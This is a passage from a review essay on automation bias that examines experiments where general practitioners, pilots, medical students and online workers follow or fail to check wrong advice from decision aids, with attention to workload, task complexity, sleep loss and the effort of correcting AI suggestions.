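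Goddard also concluded, on different grounds, that the GPs could not reliably tell good advice from bad. Of the 95 changes that turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, 27 (28.4 per cent) were for the worse. This is very close to the 30 per cent of cases with wrong advice, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is fair because the GPs' first answers were right about half the time. But with only 95 changes, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from about 19 to 38 per cent, so the GPs may have had a moderate ability to spot bad advice that the experiment was too small to detect.

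The GPs rated their confidence no lower after a harmful change than after a helpful one. This differed from the pilot, where users had told Goddard that wrong advice made them less sure.

### Who switched, and who made errors

Goddard tested several possible influences on switching, which covers any change of prescription, helpful or harmful, and on negative consultations. The GPs switched 117 times, and 24 of the 26 did so at least once. Fifteen had at least one negative consultation. The table gives p-values where she reports them. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

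| Influence | Switching | Negative consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rather than medium case | More, not significant (0.06) | No significant difference |
| Higher trust in decision aids generally | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Higher trust in this aid | More (below 0.05) | More, not significant (0.07) |
| Lower confidence in the first answer | More (below 0.0005) | No test reported |
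| Less clinical experience | More (below 0.05) | More, not significant (0.07) |
| Less frequent use of decision aids | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Three influences predicted switching, but none significantly predicted the errors. GPs who switched more tended to have more negative consultations (a correlation of 0.69), partly because every negative consultation is also a switch.

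Goddard's abstract lists task difficulty among the factors that influenced switching, but the test narrowly missed significance. The p-value of 0.06 also corresponds to a one-tailed test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.12, and the two values of 0.07 in the table would become about 0.14.

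The difficulty labels seem reasonable. Raters had agreed poorly about the original 35 cases, so Goddard kept the 20 with the most agreement, and the GPs did get more of the hard ones wrong at first. But this also left them with fewer correct answers to lose in the hard cases. Suppose the GPs were right at first in 60 per cent of medium cases and 40 per cent of hard ones. Each group included 78 cases with wrong advice, so they would have had about 47 correct answers to lose in the medium cases and 31 in the hard ones. Equal numbers of losses would mean that a correct answer was one and a half times as likely to be lost in a hard case. Goddard compared the numbers of losses, so her finding of no difference does not rule out that difficulty made GPs more or less susceptible to wrong advice.

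The GPs' opinion of decision aids in general, which they gave at the start, was unrelated to what they did, but the 18 who trusted this particular aid switched more than the eight who distrusted it. However, they rated the aid after the last case, so a GP who had just accepted a lot of its advice might well have reported trusting it for that reason. Distrust did not guarantee safety. Four GPs wrote that they found the aid unreliable, yet all four had changed prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two of them had made negative consultations.

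Confidence had the clearest relationship with switching. Among GPs who changed anything, average confidence in the first answer was 3.76 out of 6 when they switched and 4.5 when they did not. Goddard also looked for a trade-off, in which people rely on an aid when they trust it highly and have little confidence in themselves. GPs with that combination switched most, but she found no sign that the two factors amplified each other.

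More experienced GPs switched less (the correlation between years of experience and number of switches was −0.61). But experience had no significant relationship with accuracy, either before or after the advice, so their greater resistance to the aid isn't evidence of better judgement. Since the advice was usually right, resisting it was often a mistake.

Goddard nevertheless recommends that people introducing decision aids watch for automation bias among less experienced users and those with harder tasks. This is a reasonable precaution. Less experienced GPs in her experiment changed their minds more often, but it is unclear from her data whether they were more easily misled.

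### Too few doctors

Recruitment was difficult. Goddard first asked professional contacts to circulate an invitation, with a prize draw for an iPod and a £100 charity donation, and got one respondent. At that point she abandoned the time-pressure condition, which needed two groups. A mailing company then emailed 3,005 GPs, of whom 119 displayed the message and 23 clicked through to the study. After more help from contacts, 34 people registered and 26 finished. GPs who volunteer for an online study of prescribing software may well be keener on such software than their colleagues, and perhaps readier to take its advice.

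She had calculated that she needed 72 participants for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The calculation, based on the pooled results of the four studies in her review, was shaky because the standard deviations she entered measured how much error rates varied between studies, not between doctors. Even so, her sample of 26 was small, and 11 of the 26 made no negative consultations. Comparisons of groups as small as 18 and eight could easily miss a real difference in such a rare error. The results for trust and experience are compatible with either a substantial effect on automation bias or none.

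Even if Goddard had found enough volunteers to run the time-pressure condition, it might not have shown much about the effect of time pressure. She planned to allow about 30 seconds for each decision, but most of her pilot users had estimated that they would need about that long per case, so the limit may not have put participants under much pressure.

Goddard and colleagues published the experiment as a journal article in 2014. Lyell and colleagues cite this work as finding that GPs changed significantly more answers from correct to incorrect after wrong advice. In her thesis, Goddard also reports a significant effect when she analyses the results by doctor. The thesis and the article describe the same experiment, so they count as one study in any tally of the evidence.

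Goddard's GPs had a single task and no time limit, yet more than half of them switched from a correct prescription to a wrong one at least once. This appears to conflict with the prevailing view in research on people and machines, as Lyell and colleagues describe it, that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks to do at once. Goddard did not record where or when the GPs took part, however, so some may have been busy for other reasons, such as fitting the study in between patients.

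## Competing tasks and attention to the aid

The view that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once comes from a theory about attention. A pilot who has to steer, manage the fuel and watch the engines can't give full attention to all three. If a machine seems to be monitoring the engines, watching them is the obvious task to neglect. The theory explains why people miss problems better than it explains why they follow wrong advice they have read. It also doesn't settle whether paying less attention to the automated task is a mistake.

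### How the theory works

Parasuraman and Manzey set out the theory most fully in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In their model, a person has some tendency to watch a particular aid less closely than they could. This tendency depends partly on the person's attitudes to technology and partly on the aid, since people watch a reliable and consistent system less. Its effect then depends on the circumstances. Even a trusting pilot will probably glance at the gauges when there is nothing else to do, but will attend to other tasks when there are some that only the pilot can do.

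The pilot then takes in too little of the information that would reveal a fault. This does no visible harm while the aid is right, but it can lead to omission and commission errors when the aid is wrong. Over long periods without trouble, the pilot learns that looking is unnecessary, which strengthens the original tendency. Noticing a failure weakens it.

Researchers had usually treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as one of decision-making, but Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias also depends on attention. A technician who accepts a machine's diagnosis without opening the relevant readings makes a bad decision because they didn't look at the evidence, just as a pilot misses a broken gauge because they didn't look at it.

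*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives some evidence for this link. The researchers used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. Readings stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, which let the researchers record what each person checked. In two earlier studies of this kind, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, generally without checking it properly. Only a minority of the people who opened all the necessary readings made the same mistake.

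Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can follow wrong advice for reasons other than incomplete checking. Some people seem to see the contradictory reading and discount it, and others look at it without taking it in. Extra tasks could easily make people skip checks or look inattentively, but the theory gives no particular reason why extra tasks would make someone discount a reading they have understood. A study that counts only commission errors can't distinguish these cases, so whether it finds an effect of workload may depend on which kind of mistake its participants make.

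### One task or three

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the two experiments that did most to establish the theory. In total, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report to the US Navy, also describes what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults.

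Each participant used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. An automated system monitored four gauges, and sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the system detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer drifting and press a key.

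For some participants, the system caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or nine, which left the person two or seven to find. For the others, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to encourage people to make up their minds about the system early and stop looking for faults.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in each of the next eleven. After the fourth block, people with the changeable system found more than 80 per cent of the faults the automation missed, while the rate for people with the constant system stayed low. When the automation stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

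Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected faults very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Detection may have been so close to perfect that reliability could make little difference.

This is much better evidence about workload than most of the studies in Goddard's review provide. Both groups had found faults at a high rate during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. People also noticed faults when they used automation without the other tasks, but detection fell sharply when they had both automation and the other tasks. Workload therefore moderated the effect of the aid.

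The comparison between one task and three seems to run across separate experiments with different people. The practice session lasted only ten minutes, while the experiment itself lasted two hours. The researchers also told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the monitoring would be automated, although they added that the automation was fallible and needed supervision. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions.

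The people with the changeable system found far more faults without doing significantly worse at steering or fuel management. If the constant group had run out of attention, catching more faults should have made the other group worse at those tasks. It seems more likely that both groups had attention to spare and only one used it to check the gauges. Having other tasks may be necessary for this kind of complacency, but people also have to come to believe that checking the gauges is pointless.

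Another experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues gives more direct evidence that attention moves between tasks. When the computer took over one of the three tasks, participants steered more accurately and responded faster to faults on the gauges, though practice reduced these benefits. Participants later reported noticing only 25 to 50 per cent of the small deviations the researchers had planted in the automated task.

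### Monitoring a system that almost never fails

The automation in these experiments failed every few minutes, far more often than an airline would accept. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies with more realistic levels of reliability, in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Bailey's doctoral dissertation, which Scerbo supervised, appears to describe the same work.

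High reliability severely impaired monitoring, which worsened as people gained experience with the system. People also trusted more reliable automation more, and monitoring declined as trust rose. These findings fit the feedback in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which uneventful experience leads people to monitor less.

People also did worse when the display was more mentally demanding to monitor. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, calls this one of the most important influences on their performance. But these studies, like Xu and colleagues' study of pilots, varied difficulty rather than the number of tasks, and a difficult display would presumably be harder to monitor even without automation.

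### Silence and alarms

In the 1993 experiments, the system failed to report any of the faults that participants had to find. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation is instead acting on advice the aid gave. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens use separate terms for these two kinds of dependence, following a distinction drawn by the psychologist Joachim Meyer. Reliance, in this narrow sense, means taking no precautions while an alarm is silent, and compliance means acting when it sounds.

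A smoke detector shows why the difference between reliance and compliance matters. If it has missed a fire, its owner will rely on it less and start checking for smoke before going to bed. Compliance falls when the detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, because the owner will take longer to investigate each alarm. Either change might happen without the other.

In Dixon and Wickens's drone experiments, where people also had to search for targets, the aid's missed failures mainly reduced reliance and its false alarms mainly reduced compliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked during a similar task. They compared a group without an aid, a group with a perfect aid, and two groups whose aids were right 60 per cent of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to missing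 failures.

An aid that missed failures made people look at the system readings more, which hurt their performance on other tasks. An aid that gave false alarms did more harm to the task it was meant to support, because people responded less well to its warnings. The two aids were equally accurate overall, so a single reliability figure would not have predicted how each would affect people doing several tasks.

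Attention theory applies most naturally to reliance, because a silent aid gives a busy person no reason to look up. An alarm interrupts, and the person then has to decide whether to investigate it, obey it or carry on. Being busy could make any of these responses more likely. Someone short of time might obey the alarm because that is quickest, or ignore it because responding also takes time. Heavy workload could therefore increase omission errors while leaving commission errors unchanged, or even reducing them.

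Goddard's general practitioners received advice on every patient, so her experiment measured only what people do when an aid gives advice, whereas the 1993 experiments measured only what they do when an aid gives no signal. This difference could partly explain why Goddard's experiment found errors without imposed multitasking, while the 1993 experiments found that errors depended on it.

### Taking suspect advice when busy

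The 2004 study by Biros and colleagues, which Goddard cites on workload, concerns compliance. It appears to be the published version of an experiment in Daly's 2002 master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, which Biros supervised at the US Air Force Institute of Technology.

Forty students, most of them Air Force officers or cadets, played the role of a weapons director, who directs fighter aircraft from a radar plane. The computer recommended where to send each aircraft. Half of the participants handled about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy aircraft as the others. Half of each group read a briefing that said an enemy attack had recently taken the system down and that its recommendations might be unreliable. Daly recorded the share of recommendations the participants accepted.

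| Briefing | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| No problem with the system | 82% | 84% |
| Possible enemy interference | 42% | 62% |

The warning halved acceptance of the system's advice when participants had little to do, but had much less effect when they were busy. The busy participants seem to have remembered and believed the warning but still accepted the advice. Everyone who had read the warning said afterwards that the scenario had included signs of an attack, and the busy participants trusted the system no more than the others did (3.4 out of 6, against 3.5). Daly suggests that busy participants may have lost track of the warning, but his data make that unlikely.

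Daly compared the conditions in pairs and found that load made a significant difference only among people who had read the warning. These comparisons do not directly test whether the effect of load depended on the warning. A direct test, calculated from his averages, gives a p-value of about 0.055, so the evidence for an interaction is suggestive but a little weaker than the thesis implies. People who trusted the system also already accepted more than four in five recommendations, which left less room for load to raise their acceptance rate.

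The larger difficulty, as Goddard noted, is that the study did not really test reliance on wrong information. Daly could not alter the software to simulate an attack, so the briefing cast doubt on recommendations that had not actually been corrupted. Sending an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and some careful positioning, while one menu command accepted every current recommendation. A participant with a screen full of enemy aircraft might reasonably have accepted doubtful advice rather than make a better decision too late. The experiment does show that load can increase use of an aid that people distrust.

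*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) found that trust in an automated aid fell as workload rose. Its 126 participants received conflicting suggestions from the automated aid and a human one. Taken with Daly's results, this suggests that when busy people do use an aid more, it is often because the aid is convenient rather than because they trust it more.

### When skipping a check is sensible

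Daly's participants raise an objection to much of this research. Checking takes time and attention, which are more valuable to a busy person, so checking less under load may simply be a good way to manage them.

A simple model, offered here as an illustration and not as a description of how anyone in these experiments thought, makes the objection more precise. A person should check the aid's output when

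(1 − reliability) × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of checking

The left-hand side is the average benefit of a check. Suppose that the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, that a check would catch 60 per cent of its errors, and that an uncaught error loses 100 units of money, time or whatever else matters. The benefit is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100, or 3 units, so a check is worth making if it uses 2 units but not if it uses 4.

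Workload can change whether checking is worthwhile, even when the aid stays the same. Twenty seconds spent checking a gauge might mean a loss of 2 on a quiet flight and 4 during a difficult landing. Over 1,000 decisions, the busy pilot who never checks will let through 30 errors that checks would have caught, for a loss of 3,000, but making those checks would have meant a loss of 4,000. An observer who counted only the errors would conclude that workload had made the pilot complacent, even though the pilot had made the better choice. Workload may also make checks less effective. If a hurried check catches only 30 per cent of errors, its benefit falls to 1.5, which is too small to justify even a loss of 2.

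Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a version of this argument in 2000, pointing out that even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will miss some faults, so missed faults alone don't prove complacency. Researchers need to compare how often people look with how often they ought to look. The Berlin experiments partly do this by recording the share of necessary readings that each person opens. But a complete check is not always worth the effort, so a person who opens 80 per cent of the readings isn't necessarily careless.

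If people could check more without doing worse at their other tasks, that would be a good sign that they are checking too little. So would a failure to respond when the stakes change. In the example above, doubling the loss from an error to 200 raises the benefit of a check to 6, so even the busy pilot should start checking again. People might also misjudge the aid. Someone who thinks it is right 99 per cent of the time will put the benefit of a check at 0.6 instead of 3, and will skip checks worth making. That explanation doesn't work for Skitka's students, who underestimated their aid's reliability.

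By these standards, the 1993 experiments suggest that some people were checking too little. Participants whose system varied in reliability found more faults than those whose system was constant, without doing measurably worse on their other tasks, although the two systems were about equally reliable on average. Among people with constant automation, those whose system missed seven faults in 16 should also have checked much more than those whose system missed two. With the other numbers in the model unchanged, a check would be worth about 26 to the first group and 7.5 to the second. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in the share of the system's missed faults that they detected.

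That comparison probably involved only about six people in each group, so it could have missed a real difference. Bailey and Scerbo did find that people monitored less as reliability rose, which is the direction the model predicts. People may well respond to an aid's reliability, but not by the right amount. To know whether workload makes this worse, researchers would have to measure how much time and effort checking takes at each level of load, and none of these experiments did that.

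### Tired operators

If automation bias results from a shortage of attention, reducing a person's available attention should have much the same effect as adding tasks. The Berlin researchers tested this in 2011 with the life-support simulation and a night without sleep.

Thirty-two engineering students trained to diagnose faults and were then tested twice, a week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half the students had the night session first. Their main task was to diagnose and repair faults, but they also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, to confirm that a communication link was working.

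The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions, then a wrong one near the end of the second. The researchers had warned the students to check its diagnoses, but none of them knew a failure was coming. Sixteen students encountered the failure during the day and sixteen at night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
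| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Tired students checked more and made fewer commission errors. Slowness could explain the extra three seconds, but not why they opened more readings. Among the students who met the failure by day, those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5 per cent of the readings needed for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. The difference in commission errors between tired students and those tested by day is unlikely to be chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04), but its size is very uncertain because each person met only one failure and there were only eight errors in total.

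The result also counts against the idea that feeling overloaded is enough to cause automation bias. The students reported a higher workload and more effort at night, yet were less likely to follow the wrong advice. The extra care apparently took attention away from other tasks, since they became slower to respond to the communication icon as the night went on. The researchers think the students knew they were impaired and compensated by concentrating on what mattered most.

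Participants' priorities could explain why sleep loss and extra tasks had such different effects. In the 1993 experiments, the gauges were the part of the job that participants were allowed to neglect, and they did so. In the Berlin experiment, the aid helped with the main job, and tired students neglected something else. If priorities are the explanation, extra work should do the most harm when the aid covers a side task. Choosing a drug is a doctor's main job, but a doctor who expects the software to flag interactions with other drugs may treat checking for them as a side task.

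No experiment has tested this explanation by varying both workload and the importance of the task the aid supports. The Berlin researchers suspected that their result might hold only when workload is fairly low and checking the aid helps a sleepy person stay awake. If so, it may not apply to a tired doctor with a full waiting room, who already has enough to do.

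## Task complexity and the effort of checking

The theory about competing tasks does not readily explain why Goddard's general practitioners gave up correct prescriptions, since the experiment gave them only one task. Lyell and Coiera (2017) proposed another explanation in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. They argued that automation bias depends on how hard it is to verify the aid's output, meaning how much information a person has to find and combine to tell whether the aid is right.

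Checking a warning light against a gauge takes one glance, but checking a diagnosis may mean going through a patient's symptoms, test results and medicines, and knowing which of them count against the diagnosis. People might be tempted to skip this work even when they have nothing else to do. The proposal also fits the multitasking results, because Lyell and Coiera thought the difficulty of checking adds up across simultaneous tasks. Watching four gauges is easy on its own, but it may be as demanding as a hard diagnosis for someone who is also steering and pumping fuel.

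Lyell and Coiera based the proposal on a systematic review. They searched nine databases for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people used automation but could also have checked its output and done the task by hand. They found 890 papers and kept 40, of which only six concerned healthcare. They noted whether participants had one task or several, and rated how complex each task was to verify. Automation bias did appear in single tasks, typically when people were diagnosing rather than monitoring and when verification was complex.

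Comparing different studies gives only weak evidence that difficult checking causes the bias. Diagnosis also differs from monitoring in other ways, such as whether people respond to the aid's advice or to its silence. Few of the studies tested statistically whether people made more errors with the aid than without it. Lyell and Coiera nevertheless attributed the pattern to cognitive load and suggested reducing that load as a remedy. Their own experiment on prescribing gives this suggestion little support.

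### An experiment with prescribing software

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a short history and a list of medicines, and the students had to order every medicine except those they believed to be wrong. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, for example because the dose was too high or it interacted with another drug. A pharmacist judged one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

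In three scenarios, the system gave a correct alert when the student ordered the dangerous medicine. In another three, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one instead. In those scenarios, a student could make an omission error by ordering the dangerous medicine, a commission error by leaving out the safe one, or both. In the remaining three, the students knew that the alerts were off. To get past an alert, students had to remove the medicine or give a reason for ordering it anyway.

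Participants could open a standard drug reference from the ordering screen or from the alert, and they had no time limit. Lyell and colleagues told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to always double-check and to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert. In fact, the alerts were wrong in half the scenarios that had them.

The simple scenarios contained three prescriptions and three other pieces of information, such as allergies or test results, while the complex ones contained eight prescriptions and nine other pieces. Each student also worked through three simple scenarios with an interruption. While looking at drug information, they had to stop, find and remember three facts, and use them to calculate a dose before continuing.

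The table gives the percentage of students who made each error.

| Scenario | Dangerous medicine ordered, no alerts | Dangerous medicine ordered, correct alerts | Dangerous medicine ordered, incorrect alerts | Safe medicine left out, no alerts | Safe medicine left out, incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
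| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Students made many more prescribing errors when the alerts were wrong than when they had no alerts. Across all scenarios, they ordered the dangerous medicine 49 per cent of the time without alerts and 78 per cent of the time when the alerts failed to flag it. They left out the safe medicine 7 per cent of the time without alerts and 64 per cent of the time after a false alert. Apart from the interruptions, they had only one task, so the result supports Lyell and Coiera's claim that automation bias can occur without multitasking.

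Correct alerts greatly reduced missed errors, to 8 per cent. If both kinds of mistake count equally, alerts like these would reduce the total as long as they were right in more than about two-thirds of scenarios.

The experiment found no evidence that complexity worsens automation bias, since incorrect alerts increased errors less in complex scenarios than in simple ones. Omission errors rose by 27 percentage points in complex scenarios and 33 in simple ones, and commission errors rose by 52 and 66 points. The increase in commission errors was smaller in complex scenarios partly because students working without alerts left out the safe medicine more often when the list was long.

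Complexity could still have a moderate effect on omission errors. A rough calculation from the error counts, which treats the scenarios as independent, gives a 95 per cent interval from 23 points less automation bias in complex scenarios to 10 points more.

Lyell and colleagues suspect that their two levels of complexity were too similar, since students without alerts missed nearly half the errors at both levels. Another possible explanation is that the complex scenarios mostly added more checks instead of making each check harder. A student checks an alert about one medicine by reading one reference entry and comparing it with the patient's details, whether the list has three medicines or eight. The complex scenarios did have more details to compare. In Bailey and Scerbo's study of monitoring, the harder display made each check more difficult because participants had to compare raw numbers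 with limits they had memorised, instead of looking for a pointer in a marked danger zone.

The prescribing experiment hardly varied the difficulty of verification for commission errors. It did for omission errors, because students had to check eight medicines instead of three to be sure that the system had missed nothing. Omission errors didn't increase either.

Interruptions made no significant difference. With incorrect alerts, the omission rate was almost the same with and without interruptions, and the commission rate was about 10 points lower with them (p = 0.08). Lyell and colleagues suggest that students recovered easily because their half-finished orders stayed on the screen. The interruption came only if a student looked at drug information, and the researchers excluded students who never triggered it. This removed 36 of the 120 students from the no-alert condition but only four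 from the incorrect-alert condition. The interruption was also a single brief calculation, which is very different from the interruptions on a hospital ward.

### What the students looked up

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, examined whether alerts had replaced checking, using software records of when students opened the drug reference and how long they spent on it. Students opened the reference in about 65 per cent of the 720 uninterrupted scenarios. Thirty-four of the 120 students opened it in every one of these scenarios, and 11 never opened it.

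When students used the reference, they spent an average of 34 per cent of their task time on it if they had no alerts, 26.6 per cent if the alerts were incorrect and 18.2 per cent if they were correct. These averages exclude scenarios in which nobody opened the reference.

The percentages also depend on how long the whole task took. Suppose a student reads the reference for 60 seconds of a three-minute task, or 33 per cent of the time. If dealing with an alert adds 30 seconds, the share falls to 29 per cent even though the student reads for just as long. The added time could explain much of the drop from 34 to 26.6 per cent, but hardly the drop to 18.2.

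The records of which entries were opened are better evidence that the alerts changed how students checked. Significantly fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the alerts were incorrect than when there were no alerts. When the alerts were correct, and so named that medicine, about as many students looked it up as without alerts. This suggests that the alerts drew students' attention to the flagged medicine and away from the rest of the list.

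When alerts were incorrect, students who did not open the relevant entry made more errors of both kinds. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think reduced checking very likely caused the errors. It probably caused some of them, but a student who already suspects a medicine has a good reason to look it up, and careful or knowledgeable students may both check more and make fewer mistakes. The association may therefore exaggerate how much an extra check would help. Lyell and colleagues also note that attempts to reduce automation bias by prompting people to verify have had little success.

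Many students opened the right entry and still made the mistake. With incorrect alerts, 46 per cent of those who looked up the dangerous medicine ordered it anyway, and about 46 per cent of those who looked up a falsely flagged medicine still left it out. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera compare this to the Berlin experiments, in which some people saw the evidence against a diagnosis but failed to take it in, perhaps because the aid had led them to think less about what they were reading.

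That can explain only part of the result. Even without alerts, 35 per cent of students who looked up the dangerous medicine failed to spot the problem. Lyell and a pharmacist had confirmed that the entries contained clear and sufficient information, but the students still had to connect it to the patient's history, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. The incorrect alerts seem to have added roughly 11 percentage points to an already high failure rate.

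Complexity affected checking, although it had not affected errors. Students spent 33.6 per cent of their time on the reference in simple scenarios and 19.5 per cent in complex ones. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple scenarios and 5 minutes 25 seconds for complex ones, so students spent about 55 and 63 seconds on the reference, respectively. These estimates are rough because the median times include scenarios with no checking. Still, students seem to have spent about a minute on the reference regardless of the length of the prescription list, or about 18 seconds per prescription for the short list and eight for the long one.

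Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera are puzzled that this less thorough checking did not lead to more errors. They suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been complex enough to produce the full bias. Testing that would require a much easier task. A simpler explanation is that students chose well what to check, since about as many opened the relevant entry in complex scenarios as in simple ones.

### Lower load among students who missed errors

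If output that is hard to check causes automation bias by overloading people, the students who made mistakes should have had a higher cognitive load than those who did not. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera tested this in a 2018 paper, *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing*, and found the opposite for omission errors. According to their later summary, students who missed a dangerous medicine experienced significantly lower load than those who caught it. For commission errors, there was no difference in load.

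They explain the lower load by saying that people are "cognitive misers", who prefer quick and adequate thinking to slow and accurate thinking. Some students would therefore have relied on the alerts, put little effort into the task and missed errors. The checking records fit this explanation, because students who made omission errors spent 24.7 per cent of their time on the reference, compared with 28.4 per cent for those who did not. Students who made errors when working without alerts showed a weaker version of the same pattern, so the alerts cannot be the only reason for low effort. Some students were probably more thorough than others, as differences between individuals accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in reading time.

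But skipping checks could also have lowered the load. A student who never opens the reference has less to read and compare, and one who doesn't notice that a dose is dangerous has no problem to solve. If that is why the load was lower, making the task feel more demanding would not prevent the errors.

Neither explanation fits the result for commission errors well. Students who followed a false alert spent less time on the reference than those who resisted it (23.6 against 29.7 per cent), a bigger gap than for omission errors. They also did not have to give a reason for overriding the alert. These students should therefore have had a lower load too, whether low effort causes errors or skipped checks reduce load. Perhaps an alert makes everyone stop and decide, which could hide the difference in load, but nobody has tested this.

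The measure of load might also be flawed. It did register higher load in the complex scenarios, as expected. But a general rating of mental effort, the usual measure of cognitive load, does not separate how much a task demands from how much effort a person chooses to make. The 2019 paper treats the two as equivalent when it describes students with lower load as having allocated fewer cognitive resources to the task. People may also rate a task as easy because they overlooked a difficulty in it.

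Skipped checks seem the simplest explanation for the omission result, because reading less would lower students' load whatever their reason for doing so. But the data can't rule out low engagement, which could be why students skipped the checks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to manipulate people's engagement or measure their load before they decide whether to check.

The comparison between scenarios is better evidence of the effects of high load, because the researchers controlled the complexity. Complex scenarios raised the students' load without increasing automation bias. The Berlin students who had gone a night without sleep also reported more effort and made fewer commission errors. Reducing clinicians' cognitive load may be worthwhile for other reasons, but these experiments give little reason to think it would reduce automation bias. They do not show what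 happens at much higher loads, since the medical students had no competing tasks and could take as long as they liked.

### When disagreeing takes extra work

In a more recent experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) directly varied the effort needed to correct errors. They paid 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted but the researchers had chosen, and judged whether the value was correct. Some participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting them takes extra effort.

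Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four of which came with wrong values and three with right ones. People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer values than people who only had to mark errors. They missed more of the AI's errors, which is the result the safety report cites, but they also rejected fewer values that were right. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the other group. That small advantage disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes and other differences, but accuracy did not fall.

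Accuracy rose by two points, so false corrections must have fallen by more than missed errors rose. If people missed 5 percentage points more of the wrong values, for example, they must have rejected about 11 points fewer of the right ones. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI without making them worse at the task overall. The same reluctance would be harmful where a missed error is much worse than a needless correction, as with a potentially lethal prescription.

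The extra step also differs from the verification effort that Lyell and Coiera meant. Participants could decide that a value was wrong before they had to supply another, so the requirement mainly made disagreeing more work. It may also have improved some checks, because someone who had to replace a suspect value would need to go back to the table and might discover that the AI was right. The prescribing software had a similar imbalance, since students could accept an alert by removing the medicine but had to give a reason to override it. This may have contributed to their high rate of commission errors.

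Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a chance to win a £0.75 bonus, paid to the most accurate tenth. The offer made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the bonus was small and most people could not expect to win it. Whether the first three values were all right or all wrong did not matter either. People evidently did not start checking less after three correct answers, although complacency may take much longer than three tables to develop. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, while sceptics rejected more values, including some that were right.

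Detection rates for different types of error show more directly how much the difficulty of checking matters. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for classifying emissions. Beck and colleagues had no group working without AI suggestions, so the classification questions may simply have been harder, which makes the result weaker support for Lyell and Coiera than it first appears. Results for one table suggest that these questions were harder. The AI's value there was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity. Only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly, and most wrongly rejected it.

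## Time pressure

The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had no time limit, and Goddard dropped the time-pressure condition from her experiment with general practitioners. Other researchers have set deadlines, usually expecting people with less time to rely more on the aid.

It is reasonable to expect people to rely more on a decision aid under time pressure. Checking its advice takes time, so hurried people will probably do less of it. Their own judgement also tends to get worse while the aid stays just as accurate, which makes following its advice a better choice. People who rely on the aid more for this second reason are not necessarily showing automation bias. But a deadline could also make people rely on the aid less, because considering advice takes time too, and people who already have an answer may keep it.

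### From ten seconds to twenty-five

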